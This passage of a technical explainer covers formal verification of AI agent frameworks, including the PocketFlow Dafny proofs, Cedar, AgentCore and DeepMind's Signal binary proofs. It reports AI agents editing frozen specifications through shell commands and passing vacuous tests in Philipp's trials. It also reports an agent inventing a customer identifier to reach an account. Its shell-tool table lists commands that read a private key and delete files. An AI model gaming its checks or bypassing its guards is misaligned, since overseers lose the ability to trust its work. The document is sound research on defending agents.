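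Moon and Varshney also express this mathematically. Let *R* = (τ, π), let θ be the language model's weights and let *I* be the implementation. The property *P* depends only on *R* and θ, so

MI(*P*; *I* | *R*, θ) = 0.

MI is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The equation means that *P* reveals nothing about the code beyond what *R* and θ reveal.

A lot of information about the code can still reach the property through *R*, because an earlier step explores the repository and writes the interface contract. PocketFlow has also been public since 2024, so the language model may have seen its source in training. The barrier blocks the most direct way of copying the code, but it doesn't make the property fully independent of the code. It also doesn't ensure that the property is strong, since a model can write a weak rule without having seen any code.

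### Three gates before the final proof

Each generated specification must then pass three automatic gates.

1. **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to parse and type-check the files within 30 seconds.
2. **Vacuity.** The pipeline reduces the proof's invariant to the requirement that the state be well formed, and it empties the bodies of the lemmas. Dafny must reject the result. If Dafny accepted it, the specification would demand so little that an empty proof could meet it.
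3. **Discrimination.** A language model inserts a plausible modelling error into the proof file, and Dafny must reject this version too.

For the step limit, the vacuity gate removes the assumption that the counter was within its limit before the step. When the agent takes an empty step, the counter doesn't change, so without that assumption Dafny correctly fails to prove that the counter is within the limit afterwards.

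The discrimination gate comes from mutation testing, in which a tester makes small deliberate errors in a program to see whether the tests detect them. If the tests still pass after someone changes `<` to `<=`, a test is missing. Goldweber and colleagues used mutation in IronSpec (2024) to validate formal specifications, and Moon and Varshney adapted that method to specifications that a language model writes. The vacuity gate adapts an older technique from model checking.

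Moon and Varshney change only the proof file, so their gates test whether the surrounding definitions and theorem reject a faulty proof. A different test puts bugs into the code that the proof is about. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind did this after verifying the Signal messaging protocol. The researchers put two old bugs back into an isolated copy of Signal's code, and their system proved the altered version insecure in both cases. This is better evidence that a specification can distinguish good code from bad, though only for the bugs tested. Human experts had also reviewed every specification.

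### A rule about a list that is always empty

Moon and Varshney tested what the information barrier contributes by running their pipeline on both example agents with and without it. Without the barrier, the step that writes the property also received the repository and notes from the earlier exploration, and the runs used 25–56% more tokens.

The file-reading agent matched the template well, and its two specifications were almost the same. The one written without the barrier had an extra condition on the history, named a particular starting node and cited lines of source code in its comments. Neither was tautological, so the experiment produced no example of the failure the barrier is meant to prevent, but a single comparison is weak evidence of how often that failure would occur.

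The retrieval agent matched the template less well. It lists the documents it has opened in `docs_read` and the approved documents in `allowed_docs`. The template has neither field, and its closest equivalents are `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`.

With the barrier in place, the language model treated opening a document as a tool call. Simplified, with a prime marking the value after the step, the specification was:

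```
if node == ReadDocNode then
  tool_calls' == tool_calls + [d]  and  d in allowed_tools
else
  tool_calls' == tool_calls
```

This does restrict which documents the agent can open, but anyone reading the theorem has to know that "tools" here means documents.

Without the barrier, the language model could see that `docs_read` was a separate field, and it left the template's field alone at every node:

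```
tool_calls' == tool_calls
```

The list stays empty in every reachable state, so every member is trivially on the allowlist, whatever the agent does. Moon and Varshney call this silent abstention. The same specification leaves `read_paths` unchanged, but that is less worrying because this agent has no node that reads files by path. The policy was supposed to control the opening of documents, but none of the three rules restricted it.

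Dafny verified both specifications, and both passed all three gates. Moon and Varshney explain that the gates check the proof's general invariants, not whether each safety rule has anything to restrict. A Dafny proof fails if any obligation fails, so stripping the invariant can satisfy the vacuity gate by breaking, for example, the obligations about the step counter, even if the tool rule is empty. An inserted error can satisfy the discrimination gate in the same way.

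They propose a template-fitness check to close this gap. Before the final proof, the pipeline would confirm that, for each rule, the model can reach a state where the rule has something to restrict. For the retrieval agent, a run that opens one permitted document would be enough. The specification written without the barrier would fail the check because none of its runs add anything to `tool_calls`.

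This check would still need some judgement. An agent that never reads files would fail it for `read_paths`, even though nothing is wrong. An agent with two nodes that open documents would pass even if the model recorded only one of them. Another test would be to delete the document allowlist from the modelled dispatch loop and run Dafny again. If the proof still succeeds, the rule was not protecting the documents.

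### The workspace rule and a sibling folder

The file-path rule is not vacuous for the file-reading agent, but it may be too weak, because the published theorem requires only `StartsWith(p, workspace_root)` for each recorded path `p`.

Suppose the root is `/work` and the agent requests `/workbench/notes`. The condition is true because the path's first five characters are `/work`, but `/workbench` is a different folder beside `/work`. An agent that read this file would be outside its workspace and still satisfy the theorem.

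Moon and Varshney do not discuss this case, which follows from reading the printed condition literally. The full artifact may rule it out, for example by normalising paths before checking them or by requiring the root in a well-formed configuration to end in a slash.

The table compares the printed condition with two alternatives. The last column assumes that the framework resolves every `..` before comparing whole folder names. In the last row, `link` is a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects to another folder, here `/home/ana/.ssh`.

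| Requested path | Inside the workspace? | Starts with `/work` | Starts with `/work/` | Folder names match after resolving `..` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/work/notes/march.txt` | yes | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| `/workbench/notes` | no | allowed | refused | refused |
| `/work/../home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` | no | allowed | allowed | refused |
| `/work/link/id_rsa` | no | allowed | allowed | allowed |

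Adding a slash fixes the sibling folder case but not the path that uses `..` to leave the allowed folder. Comparing folder names fixes both. No rule about the text of a path can detect the symbolic link, because the text doesn't show where the link leads. The framework has to use the operating system to find out which file it is about to open.

Someone reviewing the policy could find the first problem by adding a few examples for Dafny to prove:

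```
lemma PathExamples()
  ensures  StartsWith("/work/notes/march.txt", "/work")
  ensures !StartsWith("/workbench/notes", "/work")
```

Dafny cannot prove the second line because it is false. The reviewer has to think of the sibling folder, but doesn't need to understand the rest of the proof.

### Letting a solver find the counterexample

A solver can sometimes find such examples itself. The Common Expression Language (CEL) is for writing rules, such as which requests a system should accept. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier for CEL that uses Z3, the solver behind Dafny, and presents it as a safeguard for policies that AI agents write.

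In one example, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a low port number or a high one:

```
request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80
```

When the verifier checks whether this is always true, it reports a violation and gives port 81 as a counterexample. Every port from 81 to 1024 would break the rule, but a test that tried only ports 22, 80 and 8080 would pass. Google describes the low range as "under 80", but the expression includes port 80. The verifier cannot detect this smaller mismatch because it receives only the expression.

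The verifier can also compare two versions of a rule. In another of Google's examples, the original allows ports 80 and 443 in production only. A rewritten version groups the conditions wrongly and allows port 443 everywhere, and the verifier finds a request outside production that only the new version accepts. Comparing versions is useful when nobody has written a separate specification, but it won't catch a mistake that the new version keeps from the original.

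A stronger check is to state the intention separately and verify the policy against it. Google gives the example of a policy for admitting programs to a computing cluster, which must reject any request that has neither approval nor administrator rights. The policy's first condition admits every privileged program in production, and the verifier finds a request that gets through without approval. A mistake escapes this check only if both the policy and the requirement permit it, which could happen if the same AI agent wrote both from the same misunderstanding.

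If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the solver cannot interpret, the verifier returns "Inconclusive". The verifier searches nested data to a depth that the user can set, so anyone relying on a proof about such data should check the limit.

Replaying records of legitimate work against a policy is a good way to find rules that are too strict. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model in Amazon's Greenlight service drafts policies from company documents, and automated reasoning flags rules that conflict. Before accepting a change, teams can see which scenarios and recorded tool calls it would block. Such records are less helpful for finding rules that are too weak, because they don't include dangerous calls that nobody has made yet.

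### Freezing a reviewed specification

An AI agent that cannot prove a specification may change it instead, as the model in VeriGuard could. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, tried to prevent this in a project where AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for programs that check solvers' answers. A human checks whether each specification expresses the intention, and separate AI agents search for counterexamples, which become permanent tests. The software environment then prevents the agents that implement the specification from changing it.

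Philipp tested these protections with deliberate attacks. Two of three attempts to edit a frozen specification succeeded at first, because the protection covered editing tools but not shell commands. All seven vacuous tests, including one with an empty body and one with an assertion that was always true, also got through. After repairs, the environment stopped all of these attacks. But the protections run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent could still get around them, for instance with a Python script.

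Freezing a specification protects it from tampering, but Philipp acknowledges that a wrong specification can be frozen too. Review is the main defence against that. The project's formal description of an intermediate language inside Verus failed four of six independent reviews, although its own validator reported full success every time. In the fourth, the reviewer constructed an input that made the system certify a false result. Almost all the AI reviewers used the same model as the agents whose work they checked, so they may have missed some of the same errors.

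### Translating requirements into formal language

Most requirements start out in ordinary language, and a language model that could reliably translate them into formal specifications would save a lot of work. Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck, citing a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were semantically correct. The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on translating descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for planning.

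A PDDL problem consists of a starting state and a goal. In one of the benchmark's examples, block 2 sits on block 3, and the task is to turn the stack upside down. The correct goal is therefore block 3 on block 2. If a model wrote this the wrong way round, the goal would already be true, and a planner would return an empty plan. That plan would be valid for the problem as written but would not turn the stack over.

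To detect such errors, Zuo and colleagues converted each translation and the correct answer into graphs of objects and the relations between them, then checked whether the two graphs had the same structure. With GPT-4o, they found:

| Test | Share of GPT-4o's translations that passed |
|---|---|
| A parser can read it | 96.1% |
| A planner can solve it | 94.4% |
| It describes the right problem | 24.8% |

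The gap between the last two rows matters most for verification, because a tool that checks only whether a translation is well formed and solvable would accept most of the wrong ones.

The percentages are less informative about agent policies. The benchmark covers three simple planning domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles, and it contains no safety rules. The 34.2% comes from a different model, Gemma 2 27B, which was trained on the task, so the two figures don't give a range for comparable systems. Many errors came from models adding object types that the supplied domain did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. All the models date from 2024, so the results may be a poor guide to current ones.

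More recent results on agent policies look better, but some come from companies with products to sell. Sondera (2026) announced a system that translates written policies into Cedar, a language for access rules. The company tested it on an 88-rule policy for clinical agents and reports that it formalised more than the 23 rules earlier researchers had coded by hand. The resulting rules blocked all 99 adversarial attempts to make an unsafe change. These figures do not measure how many of the translated rules matched the originals, or how often they would block legitimate work.

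### Blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks

A policy can say exactly what its author meant and still leave the agent unable to do its job. The survey seems to give an example, reporting that blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed safely and correctly in most settings, but the original study supports a narrower conclusion.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark used to test SEVerA. They compared an ordinary agent with one that had a planning step and a safety gate. The gate was the same language model with a different prompt, which included the company's rules. It either approved each proposed action or refused it and explained what was wrong. After three refusals in one turn, the system let the last proposal through,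 though this happened in only 28 runs.

| Model and domain | Tasks completed, no gate | Completed safely, no gate | Tasks completed, with gate | Completed safely, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

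The 94% figure is only for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. The agents completed very few tasks safely even without the gate, so blocking did not cause the low rate. The gate barely changed how many tasks they completed overall, but the gate and the planning step together at least doubled token use.

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures in retail involved invented identifiers. In one run without the gate, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted these details and gave the agent access to an account, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. Sah and colleagues found that a gate that only reads text has difficulty determining where an identifier came from. They recommend using ordinary code to reject any identifier missing from earlier tool results.

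The study covers only models with 9 billion and 20 billion parameters, and larger models might recover better from a refusal. Even small models do not always have a low rate of safe success. SEVerA's airline agent, which used an 8-billion-parameter model, passed more than half of its tasks without violations, though the benchmark version, rules and training were different.

The retail results also show why a safety proof doesn't establish that an agent is useful: the proof holds however few tasks the agent completes. With the gate, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.5% of the retail tasks but only 0.6% safely. If a verified gate blocked every violation, the model would complete only 0.6% of the retail tasks unless it found permitted ways to finish the ones it had completed unsafely.

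A dispatch loop that refused every request would satisfy all three PocketFlow rules, and it would also refine the abstract system if that system permits refusals. Adding a rule against unnecessary refusals to the specification can exclude such a loop. For the small agent, the rule might require that whenever the model requests a file inside the workspace and steps remain, the framework reads that file. This rule concerns a single step, so the same proof method applies. Philipp makes a similar suggestion about programs that check solvers' answers. A checker that secretly rejects some valid answers can still satisfy a theorem about the answers it accepts, so reviewers could also demand a proof that it accepts every valid one.

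Even then, the model might request the wrong files or misread the right ones. Developers have to run the agent on realistic tasks to measure how often it gives users what they asked for.

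## Connecting the proof to the code that runs

A good rule protects users only if the program on their machines follows it. Engineers can connect a proof to a running program in three ways: write the program in the proof tool's own language and compile it, write it by hand and test it against a verified model, or prove properties of the machine code.

| Method | Example | What runs | What users must trust, besides the specification and the proof tool |
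|---|---|---|---|
| Compile verified source | PocketFlow | Python that Dafny generates | The compiler, the Python runtime and the hand-written code at the edges |
| Compare with a verified model | Cedar, a language for access rules | Hand-written Rust | Agreement on untested inputs, the parts outside the model and the Rust compiler |
| Prove the machine code | Signal's messaging library | The binary itself | The formal description of the processor and operating system, and the hardware |

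### From Dafny to Python

Moon and Varshney chose compilation. Four artefacts lie between their policy and a running agent:

1. The abstract system from the refinement proof.
2. The operational state machine, which is the concrete system in that proof.
3. An executable Dafny program. Its methods have contracts, and Dafny proves that the program follows the state machine.
4. A Python program, which Dafny's compiler generates from the executable one.

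The state machine is not itself a program. It is a relation, `Next(c, v, v', evt)`, which is true or false of a state before a step, a state after it and an event. For the step limit, the relation might require the new count to equal the old count plus one, but something still has to do the addition. In outline, a contract can tie the two together like this:

```
method Step(c: Constants, v: Variables)
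    returns (v': Variables, evt: Event)
  requires v.WF(c) && Inv(c, v)
  ensures  Next(c, v, v', evt)
```

If the programmer forgets to raise the counter, the postcondition is false and Dafny rejects the method.

Moon and Varshney write that their theorem establishes safety for the operational state machine, "not relative to the running Python". The method contracts extend the result to the executable Dafny program, but no proof covers the translation into Python. If the compiler turned `<` into `<=`, the small agent would take 21 steps and every Dafny proof would still be valid.

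Similar compiler bugs do occur. In *Testing Dafny* (2022), Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues used randomly generated programs to test Dafny's verifier and its compilers to C#, Java, Go and JavaScript. They found 31 bugs, all of which Dafny's developers confirmed. The study did not test the Python compiler or measure how often an ordinary program would run into such a bug.

The state machine also leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware behaviour. Moon and Varshney call these omissions a standard limitation of formal verification, which is fair for hardware but less so for concurrency, since PocketFlow has parallel nodes.

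### One request through the compiled agent

The compiled loop gets its actions from a method that stands in for the language model. This method has no body in Dafny, so the compiler emits a call to a small hand-written Python module, the shim. The shim calls an action provider, a function that the developer supplies when the agent starts. In a test, the provider can be a script that returns a prepared list of actions.

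In the small agent, a request to read `march.txt` might pass through five steps:

1. The provider sends the conversation to the model and receives text.
2. The parser turns the text into the action `Read("/work/notes/march.txt")`.
3. The shim passes this action to the compiled loop.
4. The loop checks the path and emits a read event.
5. Python code opens the file and adds its contents to the conversation.

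Only the fourth step comes from verified source. The fifth step deserves as much attention as the parser, because an event is only a value in memory until some code acts on it. If that code opens a different file from the one named in the event, the agent has broken the policy even though the loop worked correctly. The assumption of effect exclusivity has to cover this code too.

Moon and Varshney assume only that the parser, shim and provider supply members of the action type, but Python doesn't enforce this. Dafny strings, for example, are immutable, and the proof can rely on that. A carelessly written parser might pass an object whose text can change, so that it contains `/work/notes/march.txt` when the loop checks it and `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` when the next step opens the file. The shim can prevent this by copying every value into a new, immutable action and rejecting any value that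 doesn't fit the action type.

The behavioural tests on sequences of permitted and forbidden actions would probably catch a compiler that dropped the path check altogether. But they examine only the events the runtime records, so they would miss a file opened without one. A tester could detect this by logging the process's system calls and comparing the files it opened with the recorded events.

### Whether PocketFlow's users run the verified code

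Someone who installs the original PocketFlow package does not run the verified code. The "formally verified, deployed PocketFlow instantiation" that Moon and Varshney list among their contributions is the Python that Dafny generated. The original package is hand-written Python, and they report neither a proof that it follows their state machine nor a systematic comparison of the two.

The difference could matter in unusual cases. For example, if a node returns a label that matches none of its outgoing edges, the original might stop, issue a warning or continue, and the state machine might do something else. Running both on the same actions would reveal a mismatch, and PocketFlow is small enough to make this fairly easy.

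The published excerpts are enough to find the loose rule about paths beginning with `/work`. But they omit the executable loop, its contracts, the shim and the tests, so a reader can't check the last steps between the proof and the running code. With the full source, a reader could regenerate the Python and compare it with the deployed files.

### Testing Rust code against a Lean model

Generated code can be slow or awkward to maintain, so some teams prefer to write production code by hand. The developers of Cedar, the open-source Amazon language that Sondera used for its clinical policies, hand-wrote the production version in Rust and a separate executable model in Lean. An earlier version of the model was in Dafny.

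A Cedar request names who wants to do what to which resource, along with some context such as an amount of money. Each policy either permits or forbids certain requests. The decision rule is

allow ⟺ some permit policy applies ∧ no forbid policy applies.

The developers proved in Lean that this rule holds for every set of policies and every request, and that the order of the policies does not affect the result. They also proved that the validator, which checks policies in advance, is sound. If it accepts a policy, evaluating that policy on well-formed data cannot cause a type error, such as comparing a number with a name.

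None of this is a theorem about the Rust code. The link is differential testing, which works as follows:

1. A generator produces random policies, data and requests, with enough structure that most of them make sense.
2. The Lean model and the Rust code each evaluate the same request.
3. The test compares the two results.
4. If they differ, an engineer finds out which one is wrong and fixes it.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) reports that writing the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and that differential and property-based testing exposed another 21 in various parts of Cedar. Property-based tests check a general rule on random inputs without a model. Cedar's developers use them for the parser, which has no Lean model. They print a policy, parse the printed text and check that the result is the same policy.

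These results speak well for the method, since the bugs had got past code review and ordinary unit tests. They also show that the hand-written code and the model did sometimes disagree, and testing cannot establish that no disagreements remain. If two programs differ on a fraction *p* of the inputs that a generator produces, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss the difference is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

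If a difference affects one input in a million, three million tests have about a 5% chance of missing it. If the difference appears only for one particular 64-bit number and the generator picks such numbers uniformly, even a trillion tests would almost certainly miss it. Fuzzing tools can do better by keeping inputs that reach new parts of the code and varying them.

Both versions can also share a mistake, especially if the same people wrote them from the same design. The proofs would expose a shared mistake in the Lean model if it violated a proved property, but a mistake in behaviour that no theorem describes could remain in both.

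### A correct decision that the author didn't expect

Cedar's treatment of errors shows how a proved rule can surprise the person who relies on it. If a policy causes an error during evaluation, Cedar ignores that policy and decides using the others. Suppose a company allows refunds and forbids those above $500, and whoever writes the second policy converts dollars to cents:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);

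forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
  when { context.amount * 100 > 50000 };
```

For a $600 request, the multiplication gives 60,000, so the second policy applies and Cedar refuses the request. For a request of 10¹⁷ dollars, the product exceeds the largest 64-bit integer. Cedar reports an overflow, ignores the second policy and allows the request. The validator accepts this policy because its soundness theorem excludes overflow errors.

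Any sensible payment service would reject such a refund for other reasons, and writing the condition as `context.amount > 500` fixes the problem. But the Lean theorems are true with or without the fix, and so is any claim that the Rust code matches the model, because the mistake is in the policy, which neither the proofs nor the comparison covers.

### What Cedar contributes to AgentCore Policy

Amazon announced Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore in December 2025. AgentCore is a set of services for running agents, including a gateway that connects agents to tools. The gateway intercepts each tool call, describes it as a Cedar request and forwards the call only if the customer's policies allow it. Customers can write the policies in Cedar or describe them in English for a language model to translate.

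When an agent asks for a $600 refund, the gateway establishes which user the agent is acting for, copies the amount into a request and evaluates the policies. The Lean proofs cover the decision rule used in that last step, as written in the Cedar model. Differential testing gives good but incomplete evidence that the Rust version follows the same rule. The code that identifies the user, copies the amount and acts on the decision is outside the Lean model, as is the agent's own framework. It is therefore accurate to say that the production authoriser has passed extensive tests against a verified model, but not that AgentCore agents are formally verified.

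The customer's setup matters too. An agent with its own credentials for the payment service can bypass the gateway without Cedar checking the request. AgentCore Policy also has a mode for trying out policies that logs decisions but blocks nothing. Each decision depends only on one request and the data supplied with it, so a cap on a customer's total refunds works only if something else keeps a running total and includes it in the request.

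Still, AgentCore's check is harder to avoid than one inside the framework, because its gateway runs outside the agent's process. A bug in the agent's Python code, or an attacker who takes control of that process, cannot simply skip the check. PocketFlow's proof is more tightly connected to its generated code, but its verified loop shares a process with developers' nodes, which can bypass it.

### Proving the machine code

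The remaining approach removes the compiler from the trusted base by proving properties of the binary. In this setting, the small agent's step counter becomes a few processor instructions. On AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture found in most phones, the loop might look roughly like this, leaving out the `done` flag:

```
loop:  cmp   x19, x20        // compare steps with max_steps
       b.hs  finished        // leave if steps >= max_steps
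       bl    ask_and_handle  // query the model, handle the action
       add   x19, x19, #1    // steps := steps + 1
       b     loop
```

The proof needs a formal description of each instruction. For example, `add` adds one to the number in register `x19`, modulo 2⁶⁴. A register can therefore wrap round to zero, which was not a concern in the Dafny proof because Dafny's integers have no upper limit. The counter cannot wrap round here because the branch allows the addition only after the comparison has found `x19` smaller than `x20`.

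That argument assumes that `ask_and_handle` leaves both registers as it found them. By convention, functions on this architecture must restore `x19` and `x20` before they return, but a binary proof has to show that this one does. The earlier assumption that `Handle` does not change the counter must now be proved for the machine code. If the compiler wrongly emitted `b.hi`, which exits the loop only when `steps` is greater than `max_steps`, the agent would take one step too many. The binary proof would fail because of this error, which a proof about the source would not detect.

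Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives another reason to work at this level: the same method applies to programs from many compilers and languages, including hand-written machine code. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 announced a proof about a complete Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program, including the standard C library built into it. They believe it is the first published proof of its kind. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than simpler ones such as RISC-V, but far more deployed software uses it.

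### AlphaProof Code and Signal's library

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied the idea to a much larger program, `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. *AlphaProof Code: Verifying Signal's Security at the Machine-Code Level* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

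The proofs cover the handshake in which two people establish a shared secret and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys as they exchange messages. The proved properties include forward secrecy, which protects old messages if an attacker later compromises a device, and post-compromise security, which restores protection after the attacker loses access.

A human-guided agent wrote the specifications in Lean, and a team of other agents searched for proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so an incorrect or deceptive proof would be rejected. According to ETV Bharat, the verification took four weeks, and agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for human review, in addition to the experts' review of the specifications.

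Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, with just over 1.2 million about the protocol and 5.3 million showing that the binary behaves as specified. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, give a lower total of over three million. By the Tom's Hardware figures, more than four-fifths of the proof connects the design to the machine code, a step that the PocketFlow proof leaves to a compiler.

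Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of AArch64, or roughly 0.4% of the total. People have to trust these lines, which are still a lot to read closely. According to Tom's Hardware, agents also drafted the definitions of the instructions, registers, memory, system calls and Linux processes. If one of those definitions is wrong, the proofs apply to a machine that differs from the real one, and Lean can't detect the difference.

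DeepMind proved that the two reintroduced bugs made the code insecure, which tests the specifications. Failing to prove the buggy versions secure would have been weaker evidence, since provers also fail on correct programs. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered, and that earlier formal work by the Signal Foundation helped the project move quickly.

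### How much of Signal the proof covers

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), DeepMind verified a small test binary that uses `libsignal` for one-to-one sessions and messages but does not contain the whole library. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that contracts and assumptions stand in for the low-level cryptographic components. The proof could therefore miss an error inside one of those components, much as the proof of the small agent's loop could miss a file-opening function that does not behave as assumed.

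The Signal app is a different program from the test binary. Tom's Hardware points out that someone could add code to an app to copy messages before encryption, and the proofs about the library would still hold.

A binary proof also applies to only one build. The x86 version of the library contains different instructions, and so does the next release for Arm. DeepMind would need at least to rerun the proofs for a new build and repair any that failed. Source-level proofs fit more easily into normal development. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs about the core of Signal's new post-quantum code. These proofs run automatically whenever engineers change the code, and they flag changes that break an invariant and might, for example, crash the program. However, relying on them requires trusting the compiler and the models of Rust's libraries.

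When an agent framework is written in Python, the binary that runs is the Python interpreter, which reads the framework's source as data. A complete proof would have to cover the interpreter, the libraries and the framework. A framework that compiles to machine code, such as the Rust harness in Codex CLI, would be a more practical target. Nobody appears to have published a binary proof for either kind of framework.

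### Where verified systems have failed

In 2017, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three research systems that already had machine-checked proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). Each system keeps data consistent across several computers. IronFleet, whose proof style Moon and Varshney follow, was written in Dafny and compiled to C#. Verdi and Chapar were written in Rocq and extracted to OCaml. All three used the same general route as the verified PocketFlow.

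Fonseca and colleagues reviewed the code and tested it, concentrating on what the proofs assumed. They found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interface between verified code and the outside world | 11 | 69% |
| Specification | 3 | 19% |
| Verification tools | 2 | 13% |
| Verified protocol code | 0 | 0% |

All 16 bugs violated an assumption that the verified code relied on. Some crashed servers, and others returned wrong results to clients. In Verdi, faulty code for converting client requests into messages allowed command injection, so a client could make the server run a command hidden inside another one. The proved part of the server handled each command correctly, including those it should never have received. One of the tool bugs could make the verifier accept an incorrect program.

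The absence of bugs in the protocol code is good evidence for verification, because distributed protocols are hard to get right. The shares are not general rates, though, because the systems were three research prototypes and Fonseca and colleagues deliberately searched the places where proofs stop. Verification tools have also had years of development since then.

The location of the 11 interface bugs is more likely to carry over to agents. The interface layer parsed messages, read and wrote files, and called the operating system, as the parser, shim and file-opening code around PocketFlow's compiled loop do. Input is harder to handle safely in an agent framework because it is free text from a language model that may be repeating an attacker's instructions.

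Fonseca and colleagues used their experience to build PK, a testing toolkit that focuses on these interfaces and automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Such testing takes little work compared with a proof. For a verified agent, a tester could feed the parser malformed replies, make file reads fail halfway and interrupt the process while it saves its state, then check after each test that the recorded events match what happened.

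## Testing the proof's assumptions against deployed frameworks

Moon and Varshney's result applies to a running agent only if every outside effect passes through the verified loop, the actions are narrow enough for the policy to restrict them, the tools stay the same during a run, and steps happen one at a time. PocketFlow's small size makes these conditions fairly easy to meet, but larger frameworks offer features that break each of them.

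### Effects outside the dispatch loop

According to LangChain's *Graph API*, the nodes and edges of a LangGraph workflow are ordinary functions that can call a language model or run other code. The nodes can therefore bypass a dispatch loop, as PocketFlow's can. The edges can too, because the function that chooses the next node can query a database or send a message. Checking effect exclusivity means reading these routing functions as well as the nodes.

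The OpenAI Agents SDK defines tools more precisely, but developers can turn any Python function into one, according to OpenAI's *Tools*. The SDK controls whether the function starts but not what it does. The SDK also offers hosted tools, such as web search, which run on OpenAI's servers alongside the model. A proof about the loop on the developer's machine can't cover the effects of these tools because the loop doesn't run them.

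OpenAI's *Using tools* advises developers to keep the code that executes shell commands, file patches and computer use in their own runtime, even when the SDK represents the model's decision. Verifying the SDK would therefore cover the decision, but the developer would still have to show that the action matched it. With both frameworks, effect exclusivity depends on how developers build each application, so a single proof about the framework can't establish it for all of them.

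### An allowlist that contains a shell

The Agents SDK has a built-in shell tool, which OpenAI says can run on the developer's machine or in a hosted container. Suppose the developer gives the small agent a tool called `shell` for reformatting notes and adds that name to the allowlist. The verified loop then handles three requests as follows.

| Request | `read_paths` afterwards | `tool_calls` afterwards | What happens on the computer |
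|---|---|---|---|
| read `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` | empty | empty | Nothing, because the loop refuses |
| call `shell` with `cat /home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` | empty | `shell` | The command reads the private key |
| call `shell` with `rm -r /work/notes` | empty | `shell`, `shell` | The command deletes the notes |

The second request does what the loop had just refused to do, yet all three invariants that Dafny proved still hold. No recorded read lies outside the workspace, every recorded tool is on the allowlist, and the agent has used three of its 20 steps.

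The tool rule limits the agent to counting words and searching text only if the agent has no shell. An agent with a shell can do anything its operating-system account can do, so the proof establishes no limit beyond the account's existing permissions.

Proving that a policy about the command's text is safe would require a formal model of the shell and of everything the command might run, because a shell command is a small program that can start other programs. Narrower actions are easier to reason about, such as a `Format(path)` action that applies one fixed program to one file in the workspace. This works only if the agent can't change that program. A coding agent with a `RunTests` action and permission to edit the tests can still run whatever code it writes. In that case the sandbox has to protect the private key, for example by running the tests in a container without the key.

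Some tools can do much more than their names suggest. The Agents SDK lets one agent call another as a tool, and that call can have any effect the second agent's tools can have. OpenAI also lets a model combine tool calls in JavaScript, so a single action can be a whole program.

### Tools that arrive during a run

An agent built with the Agents SDK can get tools from local or remote MCP servers. It can also use tool search, which loads some tool definitions only when the model needs them. The PocketFlow theorem, by contrast, refers to a single allowlist for the whole run.

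That theorem can still apply if the developer lists every acceptable tool in advance. The loop will then block any other tool a server offers. But if loading a tool automatically adds it to the allowlist, the rule no longer restricts anything.

An administrator might also need to change the list while an agent is running. Suppose `send_mail` is on the list when the agent calls it at step 3, and the administrator removes it at step 5. The invariant that every recorded tool is on the allowlist is now false, although the agent did nothing wrong. The rule should instead compare each call with the list in force at the time:

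*t*ₖ ∈ *A*ₖ for every step *k* that calls a tool,

where *t*ₖ is the tool and *A*ₖ is the allowlist just before the step. Moon and Varshney's policy can express this because it refers to the state before each step.

However, whoever runs a remote server can change what `search_text` does without changing its name. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* says that when the SDK manages the connection to an MCP server, the developer's runtime is responsible for the connection, approvals and network boundaries.

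Developers set the structure of a LangGraph graph when they compile it, but a paused run resumes with its saved state on whichever graph they have compiled most recently. If a refund pauses for approval on Friday and the company deploys a new version before it resumes on Monday, a proof about the old graph would not cover the rest of the run. To cover it, a proof about the new graph would have to show that states saved by the old version satisfy the new version's invariant.

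### Parallel steps, retries and resumption

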